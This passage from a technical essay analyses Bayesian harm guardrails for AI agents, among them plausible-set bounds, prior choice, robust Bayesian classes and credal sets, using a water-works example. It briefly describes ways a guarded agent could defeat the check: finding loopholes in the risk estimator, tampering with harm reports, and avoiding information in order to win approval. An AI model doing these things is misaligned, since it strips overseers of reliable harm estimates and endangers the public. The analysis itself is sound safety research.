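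As long as the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set can't be below the true one. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every action that the guardrail accepts during the run has a true harm probability of at most C. The failure probability δ applies once to the whole run, while C applies to each action. Over $n$ accepted actions, the total probability of harm is at most δ + $n$C. With δ = 0.01, C = 0.000001 and 1,000 actions, this comes to 0.011, nearly all of it from δ. To bring the total below one in a hundred, the builder would have to lower δ, and therefore α as well. (The real risk may be smaller. If the truth drops out, another hypothesis that is still in the set may predict just as much harm.)

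### Why the limit on the weight can't be much better

A better proof couldn't raise the limit on the weight by much without further assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show this with an example of two hypotheses. Suppose the truth has a prior of 0.02 and its rival 0.98. The first observation is either 0 or 1. A 1 has a probability of only 0.01 under the truth, but it is certain under the rival. After that, every observation is a fair coin flip under both hypotheses. If the first observation is 1, the weight of the truth becomes

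$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.01}{0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 0.000204$$

The true hypothesis's weight then stays at 0.000204 forever, because the coin flips don't distinguish the two hypotheses. This happens 1% of the time, and the theorem's limit for δ = 0.01 is 0.0002, just below that weight. The truth is last in the ranking, so the running total is 1, and any relative cutoff above 0.000204 would exclude it permanently.

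The odds against the truth equal W − 1, so they are also a supermartingale. The probability that they rise a hundredfold, from 49 to 1 to 4,900 to 1, is exactly 1%, which is the maximum that Ville's inequality allows.

The inequality gives a worst-case bound, which is usually somewhat loose because W moves in jumps and tends to overshoot the threshold when it first crosses it. Ramdas and colleagues regard this effect as fairly small in practice.

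In the example, one misleading observation does lasting damage because no later observation is informative. The same could happen at the water works if a single faulty laboratory test counted against hypothesis 3 and all later data came from ordinary doses, for which the hypotheses give the same predictions.

### The weaker bound from weight times harm

The limit on the weight also leads to a bound that doesn't need a plausible set. The product of weight and harm probability for the true hypothesis can't exceed the largest product of any hypothesis. Dividing by the weight of the truth, which is at least δ times its prior with a probability of at least 1 − δ, gives

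$$r_* \le \frac{\text{largest product}}{\delta \times \text{prior of the truth}}$$

For the higher dose, the largest product is 0.018. With δ at 0.01, the bound is 0.018 / 0.0002 = 90 if hypothesis 3 is true. Even if hypothesis 1 is true, with its prior of 0.90, the bound is 2. Both bounds are useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The bound is just as unhelpful for an action that is clearly safe. Suppose all three hypotheses put the harm probability of some action at 0.001. The worst case over the plausible set is then 0.001, and the guardrail accepts the action. But hypothesis 1 has a product of 0.0009, so the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0002, or 4.5. To guarantee a true harm probability of at most 0.05 with this bound, the guardrail would have to reject any action for which some product exceeds 0.00001. It would then reject this action because of hypothesis 1 alone, whose large weight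 puts its product above that threshold.

The bound based on the plausible set avoids this problem because it compares harm probabilities directly.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is realizability, which means that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. The proof requires a positive α below δ times that prior, and no such α exists if the prior is zero. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a guarantee relative to the posterior rather than the truth. The paper leaves open whether the posterior adequately recognizes the relevant hazards.

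The list of hypotheses must also be finite or countable, which still allows it to include every possible computer program. But suppose the corrosion rate of a pipe could be any number between 0 and 1, with the prior spread smoothly over all of them. Each exact rate would then have a prior of zero, and the theorem wouldn't cover any of them. The builder could use a grid of a thousand rates instead, but the true rate would probably lie between two grid points, so strictly speaking the true hypothesis would be missing.

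The proof requires exact posteriors because it applies Bayes' rule at every step. A neural network that approximates them may give the true hypothesis far too little weight, and the proof doesn't limit this error. Bengio and colleagues list correcting for such errors conservatively as an open problem. They also ask how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

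Each hypothesis must give a harm probability for every action, and the true hypothesis must give the correct ones. The data need not contain any information about harm, and the hypotheses may make the same predictions about all of the data, as they do about the works' records. The convergence result for independent data doesn't allow the hypotheses to match in this way, but the more general theorem does. A hypothesis that predicts every reading correctly but gives the wrong harm probabilities is not the true one, so keeping it in the set doesn't protect anyone.

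Finally, the observations must come from the true hypothesis. This could fail if the works gets its data on harm from a reporting system that somebody can tamper with. Suppose harm means people fell ill under one hypothesis, and means the system recorded an illness under another. As long as the reports are accurate, both hypotheses fit equally well, and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. Once the reports are false, the data favor the hypothesis about recorded illness, even though people are still falling ill. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the set until the first false report. If tampering also counts as harm under the hypothesis about actual illness, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

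### How far the worst case can be from the truth

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem only guarantees that the guardrail won't underestimate harm. The guardrail could still overestimate harm so much that it blocks every useful action. A guardrail that assigned every action a harm probability of 1 would satisfy the same inequality.

Bengio and colleagues examined the gap in a simulated game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features add to its average reward. A reward above a threshold counts as harm. The 1,024 possible strings have equal priors, so the theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α that the worst case is no lower than the true harm probability. If α is above about 0.001, this bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

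In 10,000 runs with randomly chosen actions, the worst case was high enough much more often than this, especially for larger α. But most of these successes came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm when α was large.

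## How much depends on the prior

To set α, the builder has to guess the prior of the unknown true hypothesis. The water works can avoid guessing, because it has only three hypotheses and can choose an α low enough for all of them. But if a guardrail considers infinitely many hypotheses, their priors get arbitrarily close to zero, and no α is low enough for all of them.

### Guessing the weight of the truth

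Cohen and colleagues use as an example the standard prior that favors short descriptions, in which every hypothesis is a computer program and its weight halves with each extra bit of length. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. A true hypothesis of 100 bits then has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.01, α has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³.

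A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, and a complete description of a water works would need far more. If the true hypothesis took 1,000 bits to describe, α would have to be near 10⁻³⁰³.

Small errors in the guessed prior matter a lot. Suppose the builder sets α for a truth of 100 bits, but the truth takes 107. Its prior is then 128 times smaller than the builder assumed, so the limit on the chance that the truth ever drops out rises from 1% to 128%, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues advise going a few orders of magnitude below the estimated weight. This leaves some room for error, but three orders of magnitude only cover a mistake of just under ten bits.

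The builder could choose an extremely small α to be safe, but this would make the plausible set larger. With α at 8 × 10⁻³³, the set would initially contain every hypothesis of 106 bits or fewer, including absurd ones. Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how much their imitation program asks for help. If α shrinks in proportion to the true hypothesis's prior, this limit grows with the fourth power of 1/prior, so halving the prior makes the limit 16 times higher. They call this a weakness of their approach.

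The program can ask much less often than that limit suggests. In the travel agency example, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the program asked about 487 times. A tiny α did little harm there because the employee's answers quickly ruled out most of the half-million models.

### A supervised opening phase

To make a low prior on the truth less of a problem, Cohen and Hutter suggest that a trusted mentor choose the first N actions while the agent only observes and updates its weights. The posterior at the end of this phase serves as the prior in the theorem. If the weight of the truth has grown from 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 0.5 by then, α only has to be below 0.005.

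The weight of the true hypothesis can rise quickly. Cohen and colleagues consider a case where half of the models confidently predict one action and the other half predict another, so a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. About a hundred such observations would raise a true 100-bit hypothesis to a weight of one half. But they also describe a case where many models almost agree with the truth and each is wrong at a different step. With a million equally credible models like this, a thousand observations raise the weight of the truth only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,000.

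The water works would be worse off still, because the weight on hypothesis 3 stays at 0.02 forever if the mentor uses only ordinary doses. The eight laboratory tests in the previous section, with four positive results, would raise it to 0.55, and an α below 0.0055 would then be enough if hypothesis 3 is true. So the opening phase has to include observations that the dangerous and harmless hypotheses predict differently, but a careful mentor will avoid many of the actions that would produce them. The builder also has to guess how much weight the truth has at the end of the phase, because a false hypothesis may have the most weight.

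### The description language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing a language, so they don't think counting bits determines which prior is right.

At the water works, shortening one hypothesis by six bits would be enough to change the averaging rule's decision. Suppose a second language has a built-in term for toxic by-products, which makes hypothesis 3 six bits shorter and leaves the other two unchanged. Its weight relative to them rises by a factor of 64. After rescaling, the three weights are about 0.40, 0.04 and 0.57, and the average harm probability of the higher dose rises from 0.0205 to 0.51.

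Such differences between general-purpose languages are limited. Any program in one language can run in the other with a translator, so switching languages lengthens it by at most the length of the translator. But a 1,000-bit translator could still change a prior by a factor of 10³⁰¹.

Statisticians have looked for other formal rules that would produce a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. Kass and Wasserman review many of them in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. They describe how Harold Jeffreys, who devised some of the best-known rules, moved from thinking that a prior could uniquely represent ignorance to thinking that people should choose priors by convention.

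### Splitting one hypothesis into several

Even with the language fixed, the weights depend on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. Suppose a chemist names four substances in the water that could react with the disinfectant and splits hypothesis 3 into four variants, one per substance, each with a weight of 0.005. All four fit the records equally well and give the higher dose a harm probability of 0.90, so the split adds no information about the danger.

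With α = 0.01, hypothesis 3 was in the plausible set. Its four variants have ratios between 0.005 and 0.0051, which are below α, so all four drop out. The worst-case harm probability falls from 0.90 to 0.02, and the guardrail accepts the dose. The average harm probability stays at 0.0205 because the four variants together contribute as much to it as hypothesis 3 did (4 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.02 × 0.90).

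| Rule | With hypothesis 3 whole | With four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cutoff, α = 0.01 | Reject | Accept |
| Fixed floor of 0.01 | Reject | Accept |
| Weight times harm, threshold of 0.01 | Reject | Accept |
| Weight times harm, largest product | Reject | Reject |
| Coverage, β = 0.99 | Reject | Reject |
| Relative likelihood | Reject | Reject |
| Averaging | Accept | Accept |

The largest-product rule fails once there are enough variants. With twelve, each variant's product is 0.0015, so hypothesis 2 has the largest product (0.0016) and the rule accepts the dose. Coverage does better because it can't leave out every member of a group of hypotheses whose total weight is at least 1 − β. This is an advantage over the relative cutoff, but coverage can also include many hypotheses with tiny weights, as in the earlier example with 5,100 of them.

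Splitting can also make the guardrail more cautious. With α = 0.05, the guardrail originally left out hypothesis 3 and accepted the dose. If we split hypothesis 1 into 90 variants of 0.01 each, hypothesis 2 moves to the top of the ranking with 0.08, and hypothesis 3 comes second with a ratio of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. This ratio is above α, so hypothesis 3 enters the plausible set and the guardrail rejects the dose.

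The theorem still holds after hypothesis 3 is split into four, but the truth can then be a variant with a prior of 0.005, so α has to be below 0.00005 instead of 0.0002. The splitting has no natural end, because a hypothesis has to be a complete account, including many details that have nothing to do with harm. Twenty yes-or-no details would divide hypothesis 3 into about a million variants and lower the limit for α to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

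The theorem even allows exact duplicate hypotheses, each with its own weight. Bengio and colleagues note that their simulated game can contain such duplicates. For example, if none of the ten options has a certain feature, the hidden bit for that feature has no effect, so every hypothesis has a duplicate that makes the same predictions.

### Grouping hypotheses by what they predict

One repair is to merge hypotheses that make the same predictions about both the observations and harm, which works well for exact duplicates. The four variants would again become a single hypothesis with a weight of 0.02, and the theorem would apply to it as before.

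Most variants differ at least a little, however. One substance might give a harm probability of 0.90 and another 0.85, so the builder has to decide how close is close enough to merge. Merging close neighbors can also link variants as far apart as 0.90 and 0.02 through a chain of small steps. The builder must then assign the merged group a single harm probability. Using the group's average can hide a dangerous member among harmless ones, while using the maximum can let one far-fetched member determine the harm probability applied to the whole group's weight.

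The guarantee also weakens when the members of a group predict different observations, because it then holds only on average over the group. With four equally weighted members and δ = 0.01, the chance that the group's weight falls too low could be as high as 4% for one member. Checking whether two hypotheses agree is also hard, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary computer programs always behave the same way.

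The builder could instead group hypotheses by whether they put the probability of harm from the proposed action above C. The guardrail would reject the action if the weights of those that do add up to at least α. For the higher dose, the total is 0.02 however many variants hypothesis 3 has. This version keeps the guarantee, because if the true hypothesis puts the harm probability above C, the total is at least its weight, which is very likely to stay above α. But α still has to be just as small for the proof to work. The groups also change with every action, so the builder loses the fixed list of plausible hypotheses. And many unrelated far-fetched hypotheses can now together block an action that none of them could block alone.

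Something similar happens with priors over continuous quantities. Jeffreys' prior doesn't depend on whether someone describes corrosion by its rate or the logarithm of that rate. But Datta and Ghosh (1996), in *On the Invariance of Noninformative Priors*, note that it performs poorly when there are nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that affect the data but aren't what we want to estimate. The identity of the substance in hypothesis 3 is a bit like a nuisance parameter.

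### Robust Bayesian analysis

So far the guardrail has used a single prior, even though nobody can defend its exact numbers. The statistician James Berger and others developed robust Bayesian analysis, which his *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes his premise that nobody can ever specify a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. By Berger's standard, an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model of the data would give approximately the same one. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) starts from this standard.

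In the global version, the analyst chooses a class of priors, updates each on the data, and reports the lowest and highest answers. In the local version, the analyst calculates how fast the answer changes as the prior moves slightly away from its starting point.

A common choice for the class is ε-contamination, which Berger and Berliner (1986) studied in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. It contains every prior of the form

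$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,q$$

Here $p$ is the original prior, $q$ is any other distribution from a chosen collection, and ε is how much error in $p$ the analyst considers possible. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the weight may be distributed in any way the collection allows.

To find the highest harm probability, write $L_i$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the data and $r_i$ for its harm probability. Let $m = \sum_i p_i L_i$ be the overall probability of the data under the original prior, and $\bar r$ the average harm probability under the original posterior. If all the contamination goes to hypothesis $k$, Bayes' rule gives an average harm probability of

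$$R_k = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,\bar r + \varepsilon\,L_k\,r_k}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,L_k}$$

If the contamination is spread over several hypotheses, the numerator and denominator are mixtures of those obtained by putting it all on one hypothesis. Their ratio is then a weighted average of the $R_k$, so the highest value in the class is the largest $R_k$ and the lowest is the smallest. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) gives the underlying fact that the class consists of all mixtures of the priors with all their contamination on one value.

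At the water works, all three hypotheses give the records the same probability, so the likelihoods cancel and $R_k$ is just $(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar r + \varepsilon\,r_k$. With ε = 0.1 and the contamination limited to the three hypotheses, the extremes for the higher dose are

- highest, with all contamination on hypothesis 3: 0.9 × 0.0205 + 0.1 × 0.90 ≈ 0.108
- lowest, with all contamination on hypothesis 1: 0.9 × 0.0205 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019

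The harm limit of 0.05 is between the two values, so the averaging rule's verdict depends on the prior. The verdict changes at an ε of about 0.034. A guardrail that uses the highest value in the range would reject the dose. The builder can adjust how cautious the guardrail is by choosing ε, from the averaging rule at ε = 0 to the highest harm probability of any of the three hypotheses at ε = 1.

The same analysis works for the relative cutoff. Over this class of priors, the weight of hypothesis 3 ranges from 0.018 to 0.118. With α = 0.05, hypothesis 3 passes the cutoff under some of these priors but not others, so the worst case can be 0.02 or 0.90. With α = 0.01, it passes under every prior in the class, and the worst case is always 0.90. So the worst-case rule is less sensitive to the prior than the averaging rule here, as long as the weight of the hypothesis that matters isn't near the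 cutoff. Splitting that hypothesis could bring its weight near the cutoff.

### What data do to the range

If the hypotheses don't fit the data equally well, the contamination grows or shrinks. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, give the formula for its share after the data, which for contamination on hypothesis $k$ is

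$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \frac{\varepsilon\,L_k}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,L_k}$$

Four positive results in eight laboratory tests are much more probable under hypothesis 3 than under the original mixture, so a contamination of 0.1 on hypothesis 3 grows to about 0.75. The average harm probability of the higher dose now ranges from 0.47 to 0.80, which is much wider than before, but the whole range is above 0.05, so every prior in the class leads to a rejection. If all eight tests had been negative, the range would have been about 0.0025 to 0.0045, and every prior would have led to acceptance. Informative tests make the priors agree on the verdict, even when they don't narrow the range.

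Al-Labadi and Evans connect this to prior-data conflict, where the prior gives little weight to the region containing the truth. They show that certain inferences are robust when there is no such conflict but can be fragile when there is. This is a problem for a guardrail because it particularly needs to catch dangers that have a very low prior probability.

In some problems, the range widens whatever the data are. Wasserman and Seidenfeld call this dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. The laboratory tests aren't an example, because eight negative results would narrow the range.

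### Density-ratio classes

Another approach limits how far each weight can be off in relative terms. As Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) explain in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, a density-ratio class has a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each hypothesis. It contains every set of weights between these bounds, rescaled to add up to 1. The highest probability that the class gives to a group of hypotheses $E$ is

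$$\overline{P}(E) = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} u_i}{\sum_{i \in E} u_i + \sum_{i \notin E} l_i}$$

Suppose the lower bounds at the water works are the current weights and the upper bounds are twice as high. The probability of hypothesis 3 is then at most 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.98) ≈ 0.039. The average harm probability of the higher dose ranges from about 0.011 to 0.038, so the averaging rule accepts that dose under every prior in the class. If the upper bounds are three times the lower ones, the average can reach 0.054, and whether the rule accepts the dose depends on the prior again.

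The two kinds of class allow very different weights for rare disasters. A contamination of 0.1 can raise a hypothesis's weight from one in a million to about 0.1, while a density-ratio class with a factor of two can raise it only to about two in a million. Someone who worries that the prior has badly underrated a particular danger should prefer contamination. The density-ratio class seems more sensible for someone who worries only that the numbers are a bit rough.

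Updating a density-ratio class on new data also gives another density-ratio class, whose bounds are the old ones multiplied by the likelihoods. Merging hypotheses only requires adding their bounds. If each of the four variants of hypothesis 3 has bounds of 0.005 and 0.01, together they have bounds of 0.02 and 0.04, the same as hypothesis 3 had before the split. According to Wang and colleagues, Larry Wasserman proved in 1992 that only density-ratio classes have both of these convenient properties.

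Choosing the bounds is harder. Wang and colleagues describe a method for a single unknown quantity, in which an expert gives ranges instead of exact probabilities and the analyst looks for the smallest class that satisfies them. This is much harder with many unknowns, because combining separate bounds for each one gives overly wide ranges.

### The class is itself a choice

The usual objection to robust Bayesian analysis is that it only moves the arbitrary choice from the prior to the class of priors. The numbers above support this objection, since the verdict on the higher dose depends on the prior within one reasonable-looking class but not within the other.

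The choice matters even more if the contamination can include hypotheses beyond the original three. Suppose someone reads the works' records and then writes a new hypothesis that gives those records a probability of 1, compared with 0.2 under the original hypotheses, and makes harm from the higher dose certain. With ε = 0.1, the highest average harm probability rises from 0.108 to 0.37. If the records were longer and the original hypotheses gave them a probability of only 0.001, it would be 0.99.

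*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* takes this objection furthest. The 2013 paper shows that Bayesian answers look robust in a sensitivity analysis if a few adjustable numbers describe all the priors in the class. The same kind of analysis can show that the answers are brittle if the analyst fixes only a finite number of facts about the prior and leaves infinitely many others open.

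Forbidding hypotheses that fit the data suspiciously well can prevent learning. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) point out in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that a strong constraint on the probability of the data makes learning impossible, and that the answers become brittle as the constraint is relaxed. In the water works example, if every hypothesis has to give the data the same probability, nobody can exploit a suspiciously good fit, but Bayes' rule also leaves all the weights unchanged.

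Defenders of the approach can reply that the class should contain only priors that somebody could reasonably hold, which would exclude a hypothesis that someone tailored to the records afterwards. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) describes this restriction to reasonable priors as the usual interpretation of Bayesian robustness, and lists Berger's criteria for a good class: it should be easy to specify and compute with, extend to problems with many unknowns, and be big enough to reflect the real uncertainty. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) also argues that inference can be brittle over very broad classes of priors and still be stable under small changes to a prior.

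This reply seems right to the extent that choosing a class is easier than choosing exact weights. The water works' chemists may be unable to say whether hypothesis 3 deserves a weight of 0.02 or 0.03, but under the averaging rule they don't have to. If the other two hypotheses keep their present proportions, the verdict on the higher dose changes only when the weight of hypothesis 3 reaches about 0.053. The chemists can discuss whether it could plausibly be that high, and run more laboratory tests if they can't agree. People can't discuss every action this way when a guardrail checks thousands an hour, so its builder has to choose a class beforehand.

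## Credal sets in place of a single prior

A robust Bayesian uses a class of priors because nobody can write down the right prior exactly. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley argued that there may be no right prior at all, because weak evidence supports a set of probability distributions and gives no reason to pick one of them.

Levi thought that people can be clear about their own opinions and still judge that a precise number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the point with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although only the first number rests on evidence. With sets, the first coin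 gets the single value 0.5 and the second gets every value from 0 to 1.

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Levi wanted these averages included because he saw them as possible ways to settle a conflict between the two distributions. For example, the ε-contaminated priors of the previous section form a credal set.

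### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A)$$

The upper probability of harm is always 1 minus the lower probability of no harm.

Suppose the chemists at the water works agree only that hypothesis 3 deserves a weight between 0.01 and 0.10, and they keep the current ratio between the weights of hypotheses 1 and 2. The probability that the higher dose causes harm then ranges from about 0.012 to about 0.092, with the harm limit of 0.05 inside that range.

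When new data come in, the standard method is again to apply Bayes' rule to every member separately. If eight laboratory tests at the new concentration all come back negative, the range for the dose shrinks to between 0.0026 and 0.0035, and accepting it is now the better choice under every member.

Conditioning removes a prior from a credal set only if that prior assigned zero probability to the observed data. The set doesn't rank its members, so none drops out for being improbable, which is the main difference from the relative cutoff.

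Suppose the builder puts the three hypotheses into the set without weights. The set also contains their mixtures, but none of these predicts more harm than hypothesis 3. With a single prior, hypothesis 3 would have a posterior weight of about 0.0002 after eight negative tests, so a relative cutoff of 0.01 would drop it and the guardrail would accept the dose. The credal set keeps hypothesis 3 because eight negative results are possible under it, with a chance of 1 in 256, so the upper probability of harm stays at 0.90.

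This unweighted set always keeps the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis never gives zero probability to what actually happens. This is a major advantage, since the builder doesn't have to guess the true hypothesis's prior or choose a failure probability δ. However, the set hardly ever rules out false hypotheses.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) starts close to complete ignorance and still learns. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, introduces it with Walley's example of a closed bag of colored marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants to know the probability that the next marble is red.

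A Dirichlet distribution is a common prior for unknown proportions. It works like a record of imaginary observations made before the real ones. If the prior is worth $s$ imaginary observations, and a share $t$ of them were red, then after $n$ red marbles in $N$ draws the probability of red is

$$\frac{n + s\,t}{N + s}$$

Walley's set fixes $s$ and includes every $t$ between 0 and 1. The lower probability of red is therefore $n/(N+s)$, and the upper probability is $(n+s)/(N+s)$. With $s$ = 2, one red marble in six draws gives a range from 1/8 to 3/8.

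For a guardrail, the interesting case is an action that has never caused harm. With $n$ = 0, the lower probability of harm is 0 and the upper probability is $s/(N+s)$:

| Trials without harm | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.0909 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0099 |

With $s$ = 2 and a harm limit of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the upper probability would accept the action after 38 harmless trials. With a limit of one in a million, it would need about two million.

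The trials must all have the same unknown chance of harm. The water works has never tried the higher dose, so N is 0 and the upper probability of harm is 1. Its records of ordinary doses would count only if the higher dose carried the same risk, which is false under hypothesis 3.

The model does solve one problem from the previous section. Its bounds depend only on the number of harmful trials, not on how finely someone divides the categories. After 1,000 harmless trials, a single Dirichlet prior with one imaginary observation per category puts the probability of harm at about 0.001. Splitting harm into four kinds raises this to about 0.004 without any new evidence, while Walley's upper probability stays at 0.002.

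The number $s$ controls how fast the model learns. As Bernard explains, a value near 0 makes it learn too quickly, so one harmless trial would almost rule out harm, while an extremely large value stops it from learning at all. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2.

No calculation settles which value of $s$ is right. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes choosing it by deciding how much of the initial uncertainty the first observation should remove. Half is a frequent choice, though described there as subjective. In Walley's model, removing half gives $s$ = 1, whereas $s$ = 2 removes a third.

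*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with accidents in which several components fail together for one reason. It finds that the model learns too fast with $s$ = 2 when the count is zero, and it argues for a range of values of $s$ instead. I find such fast learning worrying for a guardrail, since the count for catastrophes is usually zero. More data don't settle which $s$ to use, because with no harm on record, doubling $s$ almost doubles the upper probability even after many trials.

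### Total ignorance never learns

Suppose the chemists refuse to say anything about hypothesis 3 and allow its weight to be anything from 0 to 1. For a starting weight $w$, Bayes' rule gives a new weight of

$$\frac{w\,L_3}{w\,L_3 + (1-w)\,L_{\text{rival}}}$$

where $L_3$ and $L_{\text{rival}}$ are the probabilities of the data under hypothesis 3 and under the other two. A member with $w$ = 0 stays at 0, and one with $w$ = 1 stays at 1. The new weight changes smoothly in between, so the updated members still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. After a million negative tests, the upper probability of harm from the higher dose would still be 0.90.

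*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves this in general. Conditioning every member of a credal set on any observation whose lower probability is above zero can't narrow a probability range of 0 to 1. Dempster's rule, another method of updating, sometimes narrows such a range.

Walley accepted the result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful in practice, and he recommended sets that are merely close to it. His model can learn because even its most pessimistic prior carries only as much weight as $s$ observations. The chemists who settled on 0.01 to 0.10 could learn too. But leaving out the extremes is harder to justify if the set is supposed to contain everything compatible with the evidence. Vallinder discusses the problem for this view in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*.

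Walley's model has a related weakness. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) adds a small chance of recording an outcome wrongly. It proves that if a harmful trial could be recorded as harmless, the upper probability of harm stays at 1 no matter how much data arrives. This happens because the set includes priors that put the initial probability of harm close to 1, and under those priors every harmless report can be attributed to a recording error.

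In one of their examples, there are 12 observations of one kind and 23 of another, and a fifth of all observations are wrong. Under nearly every prior in the credal set, the probability of the first kind is about 0.34. It reaches 1 only for priors with $t$ in the last hundred-thousandth of the range, but those priors determine the upper probability. Any real record of harm contains some errors, so a guardrail can't use the model unless its builder excludes these extreme priors.

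### Dilation

Two coins are enough to show the dilation that Seidenfeld and Wasserman described, in which a range widens whatever someone observes.

Take a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, $q$, could be anything from 0 to 1. Toss both without looking. The probability that they match is

$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

for every value of $q$, so every member of the credal set agrees on one half. Now look at the fair coin. If it shows heads, the coins match only if the second coin also shows heads, which has a probability of $q$. If it shows tails, the probability of a match is $1-q$. In both cases, the range for a match goes from exactly 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) uses much the same example and concludes that the original belief seems too precise, or the later one too imprecise, or both.

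This could make a guardrail behave strangely. Suppose a disinfectant comes in two forms, and each delivery is equally likely to contain either. One form has a 0.08 chance of causing harm in acidic water, and the other has the same chance in alkaline water. Both are otherwise harmless. Nobody knows how likely the water is to be acidic.

Before the label is read, every member of the credal set assigns a harm probability of 0.04, and the guardrail accepts the delivery. Once it is read, the members' probabilities range from 0 to 0.08, and the guardrail rejects the delivery whichever form it is. An agent that wants approval therefore has an incentive not to read the label. If the works used every delivery, its long-run rate of harm would be 0.04 however often the water is acidic. That rate is below the limit, so the guardrail doesn't need to reject every delivery after the labels are read.

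The worst-case rule over a plausible set has the same problem. If the set contains one hypothesis on which the water is always acidic and another on which it is always alkaline, the numbers are the same as above. The averaging rule avoids this problem, since a single prior's harm probability can't rise after every possible observation.

Philosophers disagree about whether dilation is a defect. Roger White argued that if you know your belief will spread to the full range whatever you learn, you should already hold that belief. Defenders reply that each member of the set updates sensibly, and that the two possible observations lead to different sets even though the range for the event is the same in both. This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but a guardrail that uses only the upper probability ignores the difference between those sets. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023)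 gives dilation as one reason to look for updating rules that can narrow the range instead.

### From a set to a verdict

A credal set gives a range of expected values for each option, so it needs a decision rule. Suppose the higher dose is worth 1 unit and harm costs 20. Accepting then has an expected value of 1 − 20 × the harm probability, which is zero at the harm limit of 0.05, and rejecting is always worth 0. With the chemists' original range of 0.012 to 0.092, accepting is worth between about −0.85 and 0.77. Four well-known rules treat this as follows:

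| Rule | Which options it allows | Verdict on the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The one with the highest worst-case expected value | Reject |
| Interval dominance | Any whose best case is at least as good as every other option's worst case | Allows both |
| Maximality | Any that no single alternative beats under every member | Allows both |
| E-admissibility | Any that is best under at least one member | Allows both |

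Only maximin always gives a clear answer, apart from ties. It is equivalent to the worst-case rule here because rejecting has a fixed value. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be incomplete, also relies on maximin.) The other three rules decide only if the whole range is on one side of the harm limit. A guardrail could use one of them and send undecided cases to a person, though there might be many.

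The rules can give different results when there are more options. For example, another option might be the same dose from a supplier who charges 0.1 more. Its range is −0.95 to 0.67, which overlaps with the range of the cheaper dose, so interval dominance allows it. Maximality rules it out because the cheaper dose is better under every member of the credal set.

Maximin can choose an option that isn't best under any distribution in the set. Suppose treatment A gains 10 in acidic water and loses 10 in alkaline water, treatment B does the reverse, and leaving the water untreated loses 1 either way. The chance that the water is acidic could be anything from 0 to 1. Maximin leaves the water untreated because that loses only 1, while either treatment could lose 10. But for any particular chance of acidic water, A or B has an expected value of at least 0, so leaving the water untreated is never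 best. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, therefore forbids it. Maximality allows it because neither treatment is better under every distribution in the set.

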